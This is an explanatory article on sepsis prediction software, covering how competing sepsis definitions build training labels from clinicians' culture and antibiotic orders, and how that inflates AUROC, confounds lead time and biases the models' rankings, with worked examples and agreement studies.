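# Sepsis Prediction and the Use of Clinicians' Actions as Training Labels

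## Sepsis, its competing definitions, and how a prediction model is scored

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many hospitals run software that uses electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of developing it. Developers train this software on past records in which the sepsis label depends partly on whether a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. A model can therefore look accurate by picking up signs that doctors are already worried, so its accuracy is little evidence that it could find a case they have missed.

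The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), reports about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it worldwide each year. In the United States, 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year involve sepsis, and 350,000 of them end in death or discharge to a hospice, according to *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*, a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

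Treatment consists of antibiotics, fluids and, when blood pressure falls too far, drugs that raise it. Delay appears to increase the risk of death. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour that treatment is delayed. The figure is an association, and studies measure delay from different points, some from triage and others from when blood pressure drops. Still, it explains why hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

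### Why no test settles the diagnosis

The current definition comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), the report of a task force of 19 specialists. It defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". The blood tests and bedside readings in a hospital record show organ dysfunction reasonably well, but the task force acknowledged that no clinical measure of the dysregulated response exists.

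Doctors can test for infection but often cannot confirm it. A laboratory can try to grow bacteria from blood, urine or another fluid (a culture), but doctors usually have to start treatment before the result arrives, and the result is often negative. Singer and colleagues put the share of culture-positive cases at only 30% to 40%. Doctors also cannot infer infection from the patient's state, because injuries and pancreatitis can set off a similar response without any infection.

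Anyone who wants to count sepsis cases, or train a model on them, therefore has to use something recorded in place of the condition itself. The task force acknowledged that counting sepsis "will necessarily involve proxies such as antibiotic commencement". In measurement terms, sepsis is the construct, the thing one wants to know but cannot observe directly, and the recorded stand-in is a proxy target. When a developer trains a model to predict the stand-in and scores the model against it, the stand-in becomes the model's label, either "sepsis" or "no sepsis" for each hospital stay.

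### The rules

The oldest of the rules still in circulation dates from a 1991 consensus conference. It required an infection plus at least two of four signs of what the conference called the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS):

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low carbon dioxide pressure in the blood (under 32 mm Hg)
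- a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

If organs were failing too, the patient had "severe sepsis". A 2001 revision lengthened the list of diagnostic signs but kept the scheme. All four SIRS signs are physiological, and most are easy to record, but they often misidentify who has sepsis. Many hospital patients who never develop an infection show at least two of them, while 1 in 8 intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand with both an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two. The 2016 task force voted unanimously that the two-sign criterion was unhelpful.

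Its replacement, Sepsis-3, drops inflammation in favour of organ damage, which it measures with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. For the kidneys the usual measure is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when they fail. A level under 1.2 mg/dL scores 0, 1.2 to 1.9 scores 1, 2.0 to 3.4 scores 2, 3.5 to 4.9 scores 3, and anything above 5.0 scores 4. A patient has sepsis if the total rises by 2 points or more as a consequence of infection; for someone with no known organ disease, the starting score is zero. (Intensive-care researchers proposed an updated score, SOFA-2, in 2025. It keeps the six systems and, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, predicts death slightly better.)

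Clinicians' behaviour enters the definition through the phrase "as a consequence of infection". The task force did not try to redefine infection. *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016), the companion study that tested the criteria, used a rule for suspected infection that a computer can run over any hospital's records. A patient meets the rule if a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics within 72 hours, or gave antibiotics first and took a culture within 24 hours. The earlier event marks the onset of infection, and the SOFA points must appear between 48 hours before that onset and 24 hours after it.

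The rule changes slightly when other groups rebuild it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the antibiotic window in reverse, from 72 hours before the culture order to 24 hours after it, and require at least two doses. A patient cultured on Monday morning who started antibiotics on Wednesday morning would have a suspected infection under the 2016 wording but not under theirs.

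The evidence for the two-point SOFA threshold comes from Seymour and colleagues, who started from 1.3 million hospital encounters in Pennsylvania, kept the 148,907 with suspected infection, and asked which score best predicted death among those. In intensive care, SOFA did clearly better than SIRS. But every patient in the comparison had already had a culture and antibiotics. The analysis therefore supports SOFA for identifying which suspected patients are in danger, but it did not test the score on patients nobody suspected.

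SOFA also depends partly on what clinicians do. A patient on norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, scores 3 or 4 points for circulation depending on the dose, and the two highest lung scores require breathing support. Four of the components need results from a blood test that someone has to order. When Seymour and colleagues derived a quicker bedside score from the same records, they replaced missing values with normal ones. This is standard and mirrors what a doctor would do, but it means that an untested organ is treated as healthy.

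The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs the large public insurance programmes, uses a measure called SEP-1 to check whether hospitals gave patients with severe sepsis a set bundle of care. The measure also concerns hospitals' income, since CMS's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) addressed participants in both its quality-reporting and its value-based purchasing programmes. SEP-1 keeps the older SIRS framework. *Severe Sepsis Present Data Element Version 5.14a* (Albritton and Witt, 2023) explains to hospital staff that a patient qualifies when the chart shows a documented infection, two or more SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, all within six hours of each other and in any order. A clinician's written diagnosis of severe sepsis is also sufficient.

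CDC developed the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) because billing records had become an unreliable way to count sepsis cases. Hospitals' codes for sepsis kept rising while codes for the infections that most often cause it stayed level or fell. CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* attributes this pattern to growing awareness and higher payments for sepsis. CDC wanted a count that would stay comparable across hospitals and years, even if it came late, so the ASE is applied retrospectively to the whole hospital stay. According to the review *Sepsis in silico*, it requires a blood culture order, four qualifying days of antimicrobial drugs and at least one sign of organ dysfunction. The organ dysfunction, such as a doubling of creatinine, must occur within two days of the culture.

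The ASE depends more on clinicians' decisions than the other rules do. It uses treatments as the signs of circulatory and respiratory dysfunction, which, as *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out, tilts the count towards patients who are eligible for aggressive care and can get an intensive-care bed. The requirement for four days of antimicrobials also makes the count depend on clinicians, because a doctor who stops treatment a day early can change whether a patient meets the definition. *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data* examined 209 patients who did not meet the ASE but resembled those who did. Requiring three days of antimicrobials instead of four would have included 13 of them.

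### One patient under each rule

To judge whether a model's warning came early, an evaluator has to decide when sepsis began, known as time zero, as well as whether it occurred. Suppose a patient arrives at 08:00 with a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 112. A doctor orders a lactate test (a blood marker of stressed tissue) at 09:00 and a blood culture at 10:00. At 11:00 the patient gets antibiotics, which continue for days, and the doctor writes "possible pneumonia" in the notes. At 14:00 a blood test shows creatinine at 2.1 mg/dL, up from a usual 0.9. Every other reading, including the lactate result, is normal.

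Under Sepsis-3 the culture and the antibiotic are an hour apart, well inside the window, so the onset of suspected infection is 10:00. A creatinine of 2.1 at 14:00 adds 2 SOFA points, so the patient has sepsis. The 2016 papers define who has sepsis and when infection was first suspected, but not when sepsis begins. Dutta and colleagues use the time of the first culture or antibiotic, which gives 10:00. Wong and colleagues use the first moment at which the patient meets all the criteria, which gives 14:00. Both studies evaluated the same commercial model and called the outcome Sepsis-3, and their results were published within six weeks of each other.

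Under SEP-1, the patient has the two SIRS signs at 08:00, meets the infection criterion at 11:00 with the note about pneumonia, and meets the organ dysfunction criterion at 14:00 with creatinine above 2.0. Dutta and colleagues, who turned SEP-1 into a computable rule, set time zero when SIRS signs and organ dysfunction coincide, which here is 14:00. The patient only just meets the criteria, because 08:00 to 14:00 is exactly six hours. If the fever and fast pulse had settled after the first reading and the blood result had come at 14:30, the patient would not have met them. A lactate above 2 mmol/L would have moved time zero earlier, to mid-morning, because SEP-1 also counts that as organ dysfunction.

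This patient also meets the ASE definition, because creatinine more than doubled within two days of the culture. Dutta and colleagues define ASE time zero as the earliest of the qualifying culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction, which is 10:00 for this patient. Their wording could also mean the time by which all three had occurred, which would be 14:00, but the median ASE time zero in their data was only 1.7 hours after arrival, compared with 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3, which fits the first reading. Under either reading, nobody could have applied the label that day, because it depends on the patient still receiving antibiotics on day four.

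| Rule | Measured in the patient | Taken from clinicians' orders and notes | Time zero here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 definition | Two SIRS signs | Infection, by whatever evidence the doctor accepts | Not fixed; signs present from 08:00 |
| Sepsis-3, as Dutta and colleagues date it | SOFA rise of 2 or more | Culture plus antibiotics; some SOFA points | 10:00 |
| Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues date it | The same | The same | 14:00 |
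| SEP-1 | Two SIRS signs, organ dysfunction | Documented infection, or a written diagnosis of severe sepsis | 14:00 |
| ASE | Organ dysfunction seen in blood tests | Blood culture, four days of antimicrobials, blood-pressure drugs, ventilation | 10:00 |

If time zero is 10:00, a prediction must come before both the culture and the antibiotics to count. But moving time zero to 14:00 adds four hours in which the model can use the orders for them as input and still have its prediction counted as early.

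If clinicians had instead attributed the same patient's fever to a virus, they might have taken no culture, given no antibiotics and recorded no infection. The kidneys would still have failed, but Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the ASE would all classify the stay as "no sepsis", and a model that had flagged the patient at 08:15 would be scored as wrong. Wong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their analysis covers only cases that eventually received cultures and antibiotics.

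Training on such labels rewards a model for using the orders as clues. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital whose protocol prescribes certain tests whenever staff suspect infection. A model there can do well by relying on the presence of those tests rather than on the patient's biology, and will then do worse at a hospital with a different protocol.

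### Turning scores into a verdict

Dutta's and Wong's groups both examined the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), a predictor built into the hospital record system of the US company Epic. Every 15 minutes it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100, based on data such as age, vital signs, laboratory values and medication. The score is not a probability, so 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each hospital picks a threshold, and scores above it can set off an alert. Other models run at different intervals. Those of Rockenschaub and colleagues, for example, estimated once an hour whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours.

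The performance measure usually reported for such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Suppose two patients with the label score 40 and 12, and three without it score 30, 10 and 5. The patient with 40 outranks all three patients without the label, and the patient with 12 outranks two of them. The labeled patient therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

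AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare sepsis is, which makes it convenient for comparing models but rather poor at showing what a ward will experience. Showing that requires sensitivity, the share of septic patients the model flags, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct according to the label. If 30 of 1,000 stays are septic, which is close to the rate in both 2026 studies, a model with 60% sensitivity flags 18 of the 30. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 970, it adds 97 false alarms, and the PPV is 18 out of 115, or 16%. Staff must check more than six flagged patients to find one case. If 300 of the 1,000 stays were septic, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give a PPV of 72%.

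A model produces many scores during a hospital stay, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as one prediction. Encounter-level evaluation counts each stay once, using the highest score before time zero or, for patients without sepsis, before discharge. Prediction-level evaluation compares each score separately with whether sepsis begins within a set number of hours afterwards.

If the patient with the fever has time zero at 14:00, and the score first crosses the threshold at 10:15 and stays above it, the model has one success at the encounter level. At the prediction level with a four-hour horizon, the 16 scores from 10:00 to 13:45 should be high, and 15 of them are. The eight earlier scores should be low, even though the patient later develops sepsis. Suppose a second patient, without sepsis, stays five days and spends 12 hours above the threshold. The PPV across both patients is 50%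 at the encounter level, because one of the two flagged patients has sepsis. At the prediction level it is 24%, because the second patient contributes 48 false alarms and the first contributes 15 correct alerts.

The drop can be much steeper with real patients. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues tested one model at a single threshold and found a PPV of 13% by stay and 2% by four-hour prediction. Which figure is more relevant depends on how the alerts are used. Scoring by stay suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but a nurse who has to answer each alert within the hour experiences a PPV closer to 2%.

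Lead time is the interval between the first alert and time zero, counted only for septic patients whom the model flagged in time. If time zero is 14:00, an alert at 10:15 has a lead time of three hours and 45 minutes. If time zero is 10:00, the same alert is too late and the patient counts as a miss. In both cases, the doctor learned nothing new from the alert about who might be ill, because cultures had been ordered 15 minutes earlier and lactate 75 minutes earlier. To warn before the lactate order, the model would have had to raise its score on one of the four occasions between 08:00 and 08:45, when it had little more data than a temperature and a pulse.

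## Four ways clinicians' judgement enters a model

Developers usually guard against unfair inputs by checking that each one has a timestamp earlier than the prediction. The 10:15 alert for the patient with the fever would pass this check, because the culture order was already on the record when the score rose. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separates four problems that people often conflate, and a timestamp check catches only one of them.

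| Problem | Example in sepsis | Caught by a timestamp check? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not yet available | A discharge code for sepsis, used to predict sepsis on day one | Yes |
| Inputs that exist because someone was worried | An unplanned lactate test, already ordered | No |
| Treatment that changes the outcome | Early antibiotics prevent the organ failure | No |
| Labels built from clinicians' actions | "Sepsis" requires a culture and antibiotics | No |

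### Inputs not yet available

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how much an input recorded after the event can inflate a model's score. Using only the diagnostic billing codes from each stay, they predicted in-hospital death across 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. Their three models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than published models that used the rest of the record. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Hospitals finalise billing codes after discharge, so doctors could not have had these predictions during the stay. Of 92 published studies that predicted same-stay outcomes from this hospital's public database, 37 made the mistake of using such codes, despite a warning in the database's documentation.

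Label leakage occurs when the inputs contain information that gives away the label and would be missing when someone needs the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use "leakage" more broadly, for any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types. Some types do not involve clinicians or time, such as having the same record in both the training and the test data.

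To prevent the version of this problem seen in the Boston study, a developer reconstructs what the record contained at the moment of each prediction. A blood sample drawn at 09:00, for example, may have no result until 10:30, and the flag that marks a diagnosis as "present on admission" is assigned after coding. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time the system stored each item.

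### Inputs that exist because someone was worried

A model making a prediction at 09:15 can legitimately use a lactate order placed at 09:00. The order is a care-process signal, meaning that it records what staff did rather than what they measured in the patient. Even before the result comes back, the model can use the order as a sign that somebody thought the patient might be seriously ill.

Yang and colleagues use a small constructed example to prove that a model can score perfectly and contribute nothing. At hour 1, a clinician correctly judges which patients will have the event and places an order for each of them. At hour 2, the model reads the orders and raises an alert for the same patients. The event is recorded some hours later. The model has an AUROC of 1 and every alert has a positive lead time, but each comes an hour after the clinician recognised the problem. This can happen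 without leakage or a bad label, because all the inputs were available when the model used them and the outcome can be an independently verified disease.

Whether such an input counts as leakage depends partly on the definition. Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage, one of which is the use of features that are not legitimate for the task. Their example is a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. A new patient would not be on the drugs yet, and for a patient already taking them the prediction is trivial. A culture order is similarly illegitimate if the aim is to find sepsis nobody has noticed. But Kapoor and Narayanan leave the judgement to people who know the field, since the same feature may suit one task but not another.

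*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that the common advice, a "no time machine rule", is too crude. It recommends that developers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions, and accepts that some leakage is appropriate. Cadence matters for the ESM because it runs both before and after clinicians order a culture, so only its later scores can draw on that decision.

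There is a reasonable case for leaving these signals in. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that human experts use them too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered the scan and why. Lasko and colleagues see no reason to call it cheating if a model predicts better by inferring such things. This seems right for a model that ranks patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The argument does not support a claim that a model detects cases doctors have missed, because the signal is absent in exactly those patients.

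The signal is also only as accurate as the clinicians who produce it. Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained on equal numbers of patients from two groups of clinicians, one whose concern is right 90% of the time and one whose concern is right 60% of the time. The model gives every patient with an order a risk of 75%, which is too low for patients of the more reliable group and too high for the rest. Its accuracy is 90% for the first group's patients and 60% for the second's. A hospital whose staff often misjudge sepsis would therefore get the least accurate model, although it has the most to gain from a good one.

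Deleting the orders from the inputs does not fully solve this. Worried staff take vital signs more often and request more blood tests, so the number and spacing of measurements carry the same information. Lasko and colleagues add that doctors tend to measure what they suspect is abnormal. The existence of a result is therefore informative even without its value.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

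Suppose the antibiotics at 11:00 had worked quickly enough to protect the feverish patient's kidneys. Creatinine would have stayed at 0.9, the SOFA score would not have risen, and the stay would count as "no sepsis". An evaluator would treat a warning at 08:15 as a false alarm, although the patient would have developed sepsis without treatment.

The risk in the records is an average over treated and untreated patients. If doctors treat 80% of some group early, and organs fail in 10% of those patients and 40% of the others, the recorded risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. This figure is right if the hospital keeps treating patients the same way, but wrong as an estimate of the risk without that treatment. The 40% is not a reliable estimate of that risk either, because doctors chose whom to treat.

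Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted death among patients in hospital with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as more likely to survive. They did survive more often, because staff tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model's users wanted to know whom they could safely send home, and at home an asthmatic with pneumonia is in much greater danger than other patients. Later researchers adjusted the weight on asthma by hand. Lasko and colleagues object that the weight was correct for the question the model had been trained to answer, and that its users were asking a different one.

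According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of proxy labels in decision-making, many prediction methods wrongly assume that past decisions and outcomes are independent. In sepsis, the dependence grows once a hospital starts using a model, because a useful alert leads to treatment that may prevent the predicted outcome.

### A label made of suspicion and organ dysfunction

The remaining problem lies in the answer the model is trained to give, so no amount of work on the inputs removes it. Let S be 1 if clinicians' orders meet the rule for suspected infection, and 0 otherwise. Let D be 1 if the record shows enough organ dysfunction within the time window. The Sepsis-3 label is then

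Y = S × D

and it is positive only when both are. *Clinical factors associated with rapid treatment of sepsis*, which used older sepsis criteria but a similar rule for infection, is candid that S records clinicians' perceptions of infection.

A model trained on this label estimates the chance that Y is 1 for a patient with inputs X. By the ordinary rule for the probability of two things together,

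P(Y=1 | X) = P(S=1 | X) × P(D=1 | S=1, X)

The first factor is the probability that clinicians will suspect infection. The second is the probability of organ dysfunction among similar patients in whom they suspect it. Neither factor is the probability that the patient has sepsis. If nobody suspects infection in a septic patient, S and Y are both 0, and the model learns from that patient as an example of a patient without sepsis.

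Suppose two patients would each have a 50% chance of organ dysfunction if suspected, but doctors suspect patients like the first 90% of the time and patients like the second 10% of the time. Their chances of a positive label are then 45% and 5%. A model that has learned its task perfectly will give the first patient nine times the risk of the second, entirely because doctors suspect such patients at different rates.

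Removing orders and antibiotics from X does not change the formula. A model that sees only temperature, pulse and blood pressure can still learn which readings lead the staff of its training hospital to order cultures. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of models for children's intensive care, recommends that where local practice drives the labels, researchers repeat the analysis with, for example, an outcome definition that leaves out antibiotics. This check is useful, but the definition still needs some evidence of infection, and ordering a culture is also a clinician's decision.

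D has its own circularity, because the label's organ dysfunction comes from the same blood tests and vital signs that the model takes as inputs. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* warns that a classifier may, in the worst case, merely reproduce the guideline. *Label leakage unmasked* describes an extreme case from autism screening, where the items on a questionnaire are the inputs and their total score determines the label. For sepsis, the circularity in D is the lesser worry, because creatinine does at least reflect the state of the kidneys.

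### A thousand patients

A hypothetical hospital shows how misleading the label can be. Of its 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Clinicians suspect infection in 40 of those 50 and also in 30 patients without sepsis, 10 of whom have organ dysfunction from another cause.

| Patients | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, suspected | 40 | Positive |
| Sepsis, not suspected | 10 | Negative |
| No sepsis, suspected, organ dysfunction | 10 | Positive |
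| No sepsis, suspected, no organ dysfunction | 20 | Negative |
| No sepsis, not suspected | 920 | Negative |

There are 50 positive labels for 50 septic patients, so the overall rate is correct. But ten of the positive labels are wrong, and ten septic patients are labelled negative.

The AUROC of a model that answers only yes or no is the average of its sensitivity and the share of negatives it leaves unflagged, if ties count as half. The first of two such models copies the clinicians by flagging the 70 patients they suspect. These include all 50 patients labelled positive, and the model leaves 930 of the 950 labelled negative unflagged. Its AUROC is therefore (1.00 + 0.979) / 2, or 0.99, even though it finds no patient the clinicians had not already found.

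The other model is a perfect detector and flags exactly the 50 patients with sepsis. Scored against the label, it catches 40 of the 50 positives and raises 10 false alarms, for an AUROC of (0.80 + 0.989) / 2, or 0.89. Those 10 false alarms are the patients with sepsis whom the clinicians missed, and a hospital might buy such a system to find them. Scored against the patients' true condition, the detector would get 1.00 and the copy 0.88.

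PPV ranks the two models correctly here, with 80% for the detector and 71% for the copy, but only by chance. A model that copied clinicians' suspicion and also read the organ measurements could reproduce the label exactly, with an AUROC of 1 and a PPV of 100%, without finding any patient whom clinicians had not already suspected. Real models use both patient measurements and staff activity, and few will come close to either extreme. The calculation shows only that a model can have an AUROC of 0.99 without detecting any new cases.

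### When wrong labels do no harm

It would be too quick to conclude that a label with errors is useless. Let h(x) be the true risk of sepsis for a patient with inputs x. Let r1 be the share of septic patients whom the label counts as healthy, and r0 the share of other patients whom it counts as septic. Positive labels come from septic patients labelled correctly and from others labelled wrongly, so

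P(label=1 | x) = (1 − r1) h(x) + r0 (1 − h(x)) = (1 − r0 − r1) h(x) + r0

If r0 and r1 are the same for all patients, this is a straight line in h(x), and it slopes upwards as long as r0 + r1 is below 1. Patients with a higher true risk then have a higher chance of a positive label, so a model that learns the faulty labels well enough will rank patients correctly. If the two rates added up to 1, the label would carry no information, and if they added up to more than 1, the ranking would be reversed.

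In the made-up hospital, r1 is 10/50, or 0.20, and r0 is 10/950, or about 0.01. If those errors occurred at random, a patient with a true risk of 30% would have a 25% chance of a positive label, and a patient with a true risk of 10% would have a 9% chance. The errors change the probabilities, which matters when a hospital picks a threshold, but patients ranked by risk stay in the same order. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) concludes that one can therefore optimise AUROC without knowing the error rates.

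Random label errors would also have limited every model's expected AUROC in that hospital to the detector's 0.89. The copy could exceed this only because the errors were far from random. Septic patients were labelled correctly if clinicians suspected sepsis and incorrectly otherwise, so a model with information about suspicion also has information about where the errors are.

The ranking also fails when clinicians tend to miss a recognisable kind of patient. Suppose older patients who are confused but have no fever have a 30% risk of sepsis, and clinicians suspect it in only one in five of those who have it. Suppose younger patients with a fever have a 10% risk, and clinicians suspect sepsis in nine in ten of those who have it. Leaving false positives aside, the chance of a positive label is 6% for the older patients and 9% for the younger. The model will therefore rank the older patients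 lower, although their risk is three times as high. The error rates add up to less than 1 in both groups, so that condition does not guarantee a correct ranking. More data would only bring the model's estimates closer to 6% and 9%.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, examined error rates that vary from case to case. They found that the true ranking is not preserved in general. It is preserved if errors depend on a case only through its true risk and are most frequent where that risk is near 50%, a pattern they consider reasonable for human labelling, and if the two error rates also meet a condition on how they differ. Under the formula, the ranking is also preserved if clinicians' suspicion depends only on true risk and rises with it, because sicker patients still get more positive labels.

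The harm from training on clinicians' orders depends mainly on whether patients with the same true risk are equally likely to be suspected of having sepsis. Training on these orders may do little damage to the model's ranking of patients if clinicians mostly miss borderline cases, but if they mostly miss patients who don't look like the usual case, the model learns to miss those patients too. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give an example of the second problem. They cite evidence that doctors test and diagnose women too seldom for cardiovascular disease, and warn that a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often than men.

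### Labels that depend on a decision to test

Chang and Wiens treat the sepsis label as a selective label, one that exists, or is reliable, only where a human chose to test or act. In the standard example, bail, a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them, so the records contain no outcome for the people judges detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes this example from the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that formalised the problem, and adds that prior decisions hide outcomes in many other fields. In child welfare, for instance, *Ground(less) Truth* notes that some outcomes appear only in cases that staff chose to investigate.

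*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on the observed cases estimates whether an outcome is likely for a person for whom a human already thought it likely, rather than for any given person. In the sepsis formula, this estimate is the second factor, P(D=1 | S=1, X).

Sepsis labelling usually goes a step further and fills in missing labels as "no sepsis". Chang and Wiens write the recorded label as the true state multiplied by whether the patient was tested, which has the same form as S × D. If two groups both have a true rate of 10%, and doctors test 80% of one and 40% of the other, the recorded rates are 8% and 4%. Chang and Wiens propose a correction, but their basic model assumes that a test reveals the true state. Sepsis is harder to correct for because cultures often come back negative in patients who have it,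 so a suspected patient's label may be wrong too.

A study of heart disease suggests that training only on patients whom doctors tested, in order to avoid false negatives, can make things worse. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using emergency patients who had gone on to an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted whether doctors would then reopen or bypass an artery, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among examined patients. When the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the following 30 days among patients with no such examination and no stress test, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than chance.

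The two figures measure different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop but not all of it. Schubert and colleagues trained a model at a Chinese hospital to recognise blocked arteries, which often show on the ECG, and it scored 0.709 on the same outcome in the same untested patients. Another model, trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Among the tenth of untested patients that this model scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

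They explain that when a patient with a normal ECG has an invasive test, it is usually because something the ECG does not show, such as symptoms or a blood result, has alarmed a doctor. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with hidden disease, and the model learns to treat it as a danger sign. Among everybody else a normal ECG is reassuring, so the model ranks their risk in the wrong order. In simulations, this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and there was disease that the inputs could not reveal. A sepsis model trained on all patients need not fail in this way, but one trained only on patients with cultures could, if its inputs leave out whatever alarmed the doctor.

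### Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example of a wrong target. US health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The cost labels were complete and correctly recorded, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, and fewer of them got extra help than their health warranted.

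Cleaner inputs could not have fixed this. The costs really were lower, so a model with perfect timestamps and no leakage would have predicted them more accurately and still missed the same people. Schubert and colleagues point out that when access to care or its use shapes a proxy, a model can predict the proxy accurately while learning a distorted version of what it stands for. The label has to be fixed instead. When Obermeyer's group trained models to predict a measure of illness rather than cost, the disparity shrank. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) have since worked on formal criteria for when a proxy label is biased, using synthetic insurance data from a similar care programme.

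Kapoor and Narayanan list poor proxies under data quality, separately from leakage. The distinction is sensible, but it means a study can pass every leakage check and still have the wrong target.

Spending depends on need and on access to care, much as a sepsis label depends on illness and on clinicians' suspicion. The sepsis label is the closer stand-in because half of it records failing organs, but it is harder to check. Obermeyer's group could expose the error because the records also held direct measures of health, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, to compare with the costs. When nobody suspected sepsis in a patient, there is often no second measurement to show whether the label is wrong.

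## Agreement studies: who has sepsis, and from what hour

Researchers have no second measurement to check a sepsis label against, so they have mostly compared judgements with one another. They give several doctors the same case, or run two labelling rules over the same records, and count how often the answers match.

### Doctors judging the same patients

Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, sent five written cases to about 575 physicians, most of them US intensive-care specialists, and 94 completed the survey. Each case described a patient with a possible infection and possible organ damage, from arrival to outcome. Respondents therefore knew the outcome when they classified each patient as having SIRS, sepsis, severe sepsis, septic shock or none of these. The survey ran in late 2015, shortly before Sepsis-3, when "severe sepsis" meant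 sepsis with organ damage. Case E was meant to be unmistakable, to check that respondents were paying attention.

| Case | Physicians who diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock |
|---|---|
| A: suspected pneumonia and a history of heart failure, then shock and respiratory failure | 48.9% |
| B: kidney infection with acute kidney injury | 48.9% |
| C: colitis with diarrhoea and low blood pressure | 36.2% |
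| D: severe flare-up of chronic lung disease, needing a breathing tube | 30.9% |
| E: bacteria in the blood, shock, failure of several organs, death | 98.9% |

The usual summary of such data is kappa (κ), which corrects for the matches that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The percentages in the table imply that two physicians picked at random gave the same yes-or-no answer about 61% of the time. Since 53% of all answers were "yes", they would have matched about 50% of the time by chance. Their agreement was about 11 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, and kappa was 0.23. Kappa was 0.29 for the original five categories and 0.18 when Rhee and colleagues merged everything called sepsis into one category. Rhee and colleagues count any kappa under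 0.40 as poor.

Even these figures owe a lot to case E. Without it, the five-category kappa was 0.11.

The respondents differed over how to apply the definitions. Ignorance of the definitions doesn't explain the result, because the 45 physicians who felt strongly confident in using them agreed no better than the rest (0.28), and only one written explanation showed a misunderstanding. In case B, 36 of the 48 physicians who rejected severe sepsis thought that the organ damage was absent or not serious enough. In case A, 23 of the 48 saw no infection, and another 16 accepted the infection but attributed the organ failure to something else. One wrote that it "sounds like cardiogenic shock", meaning shock caused by the heart.

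The survey does not show how often doctors on a ward disagree. It had only five cases, four of them open to dispute, and about one in six of the physicians contacted completed it.

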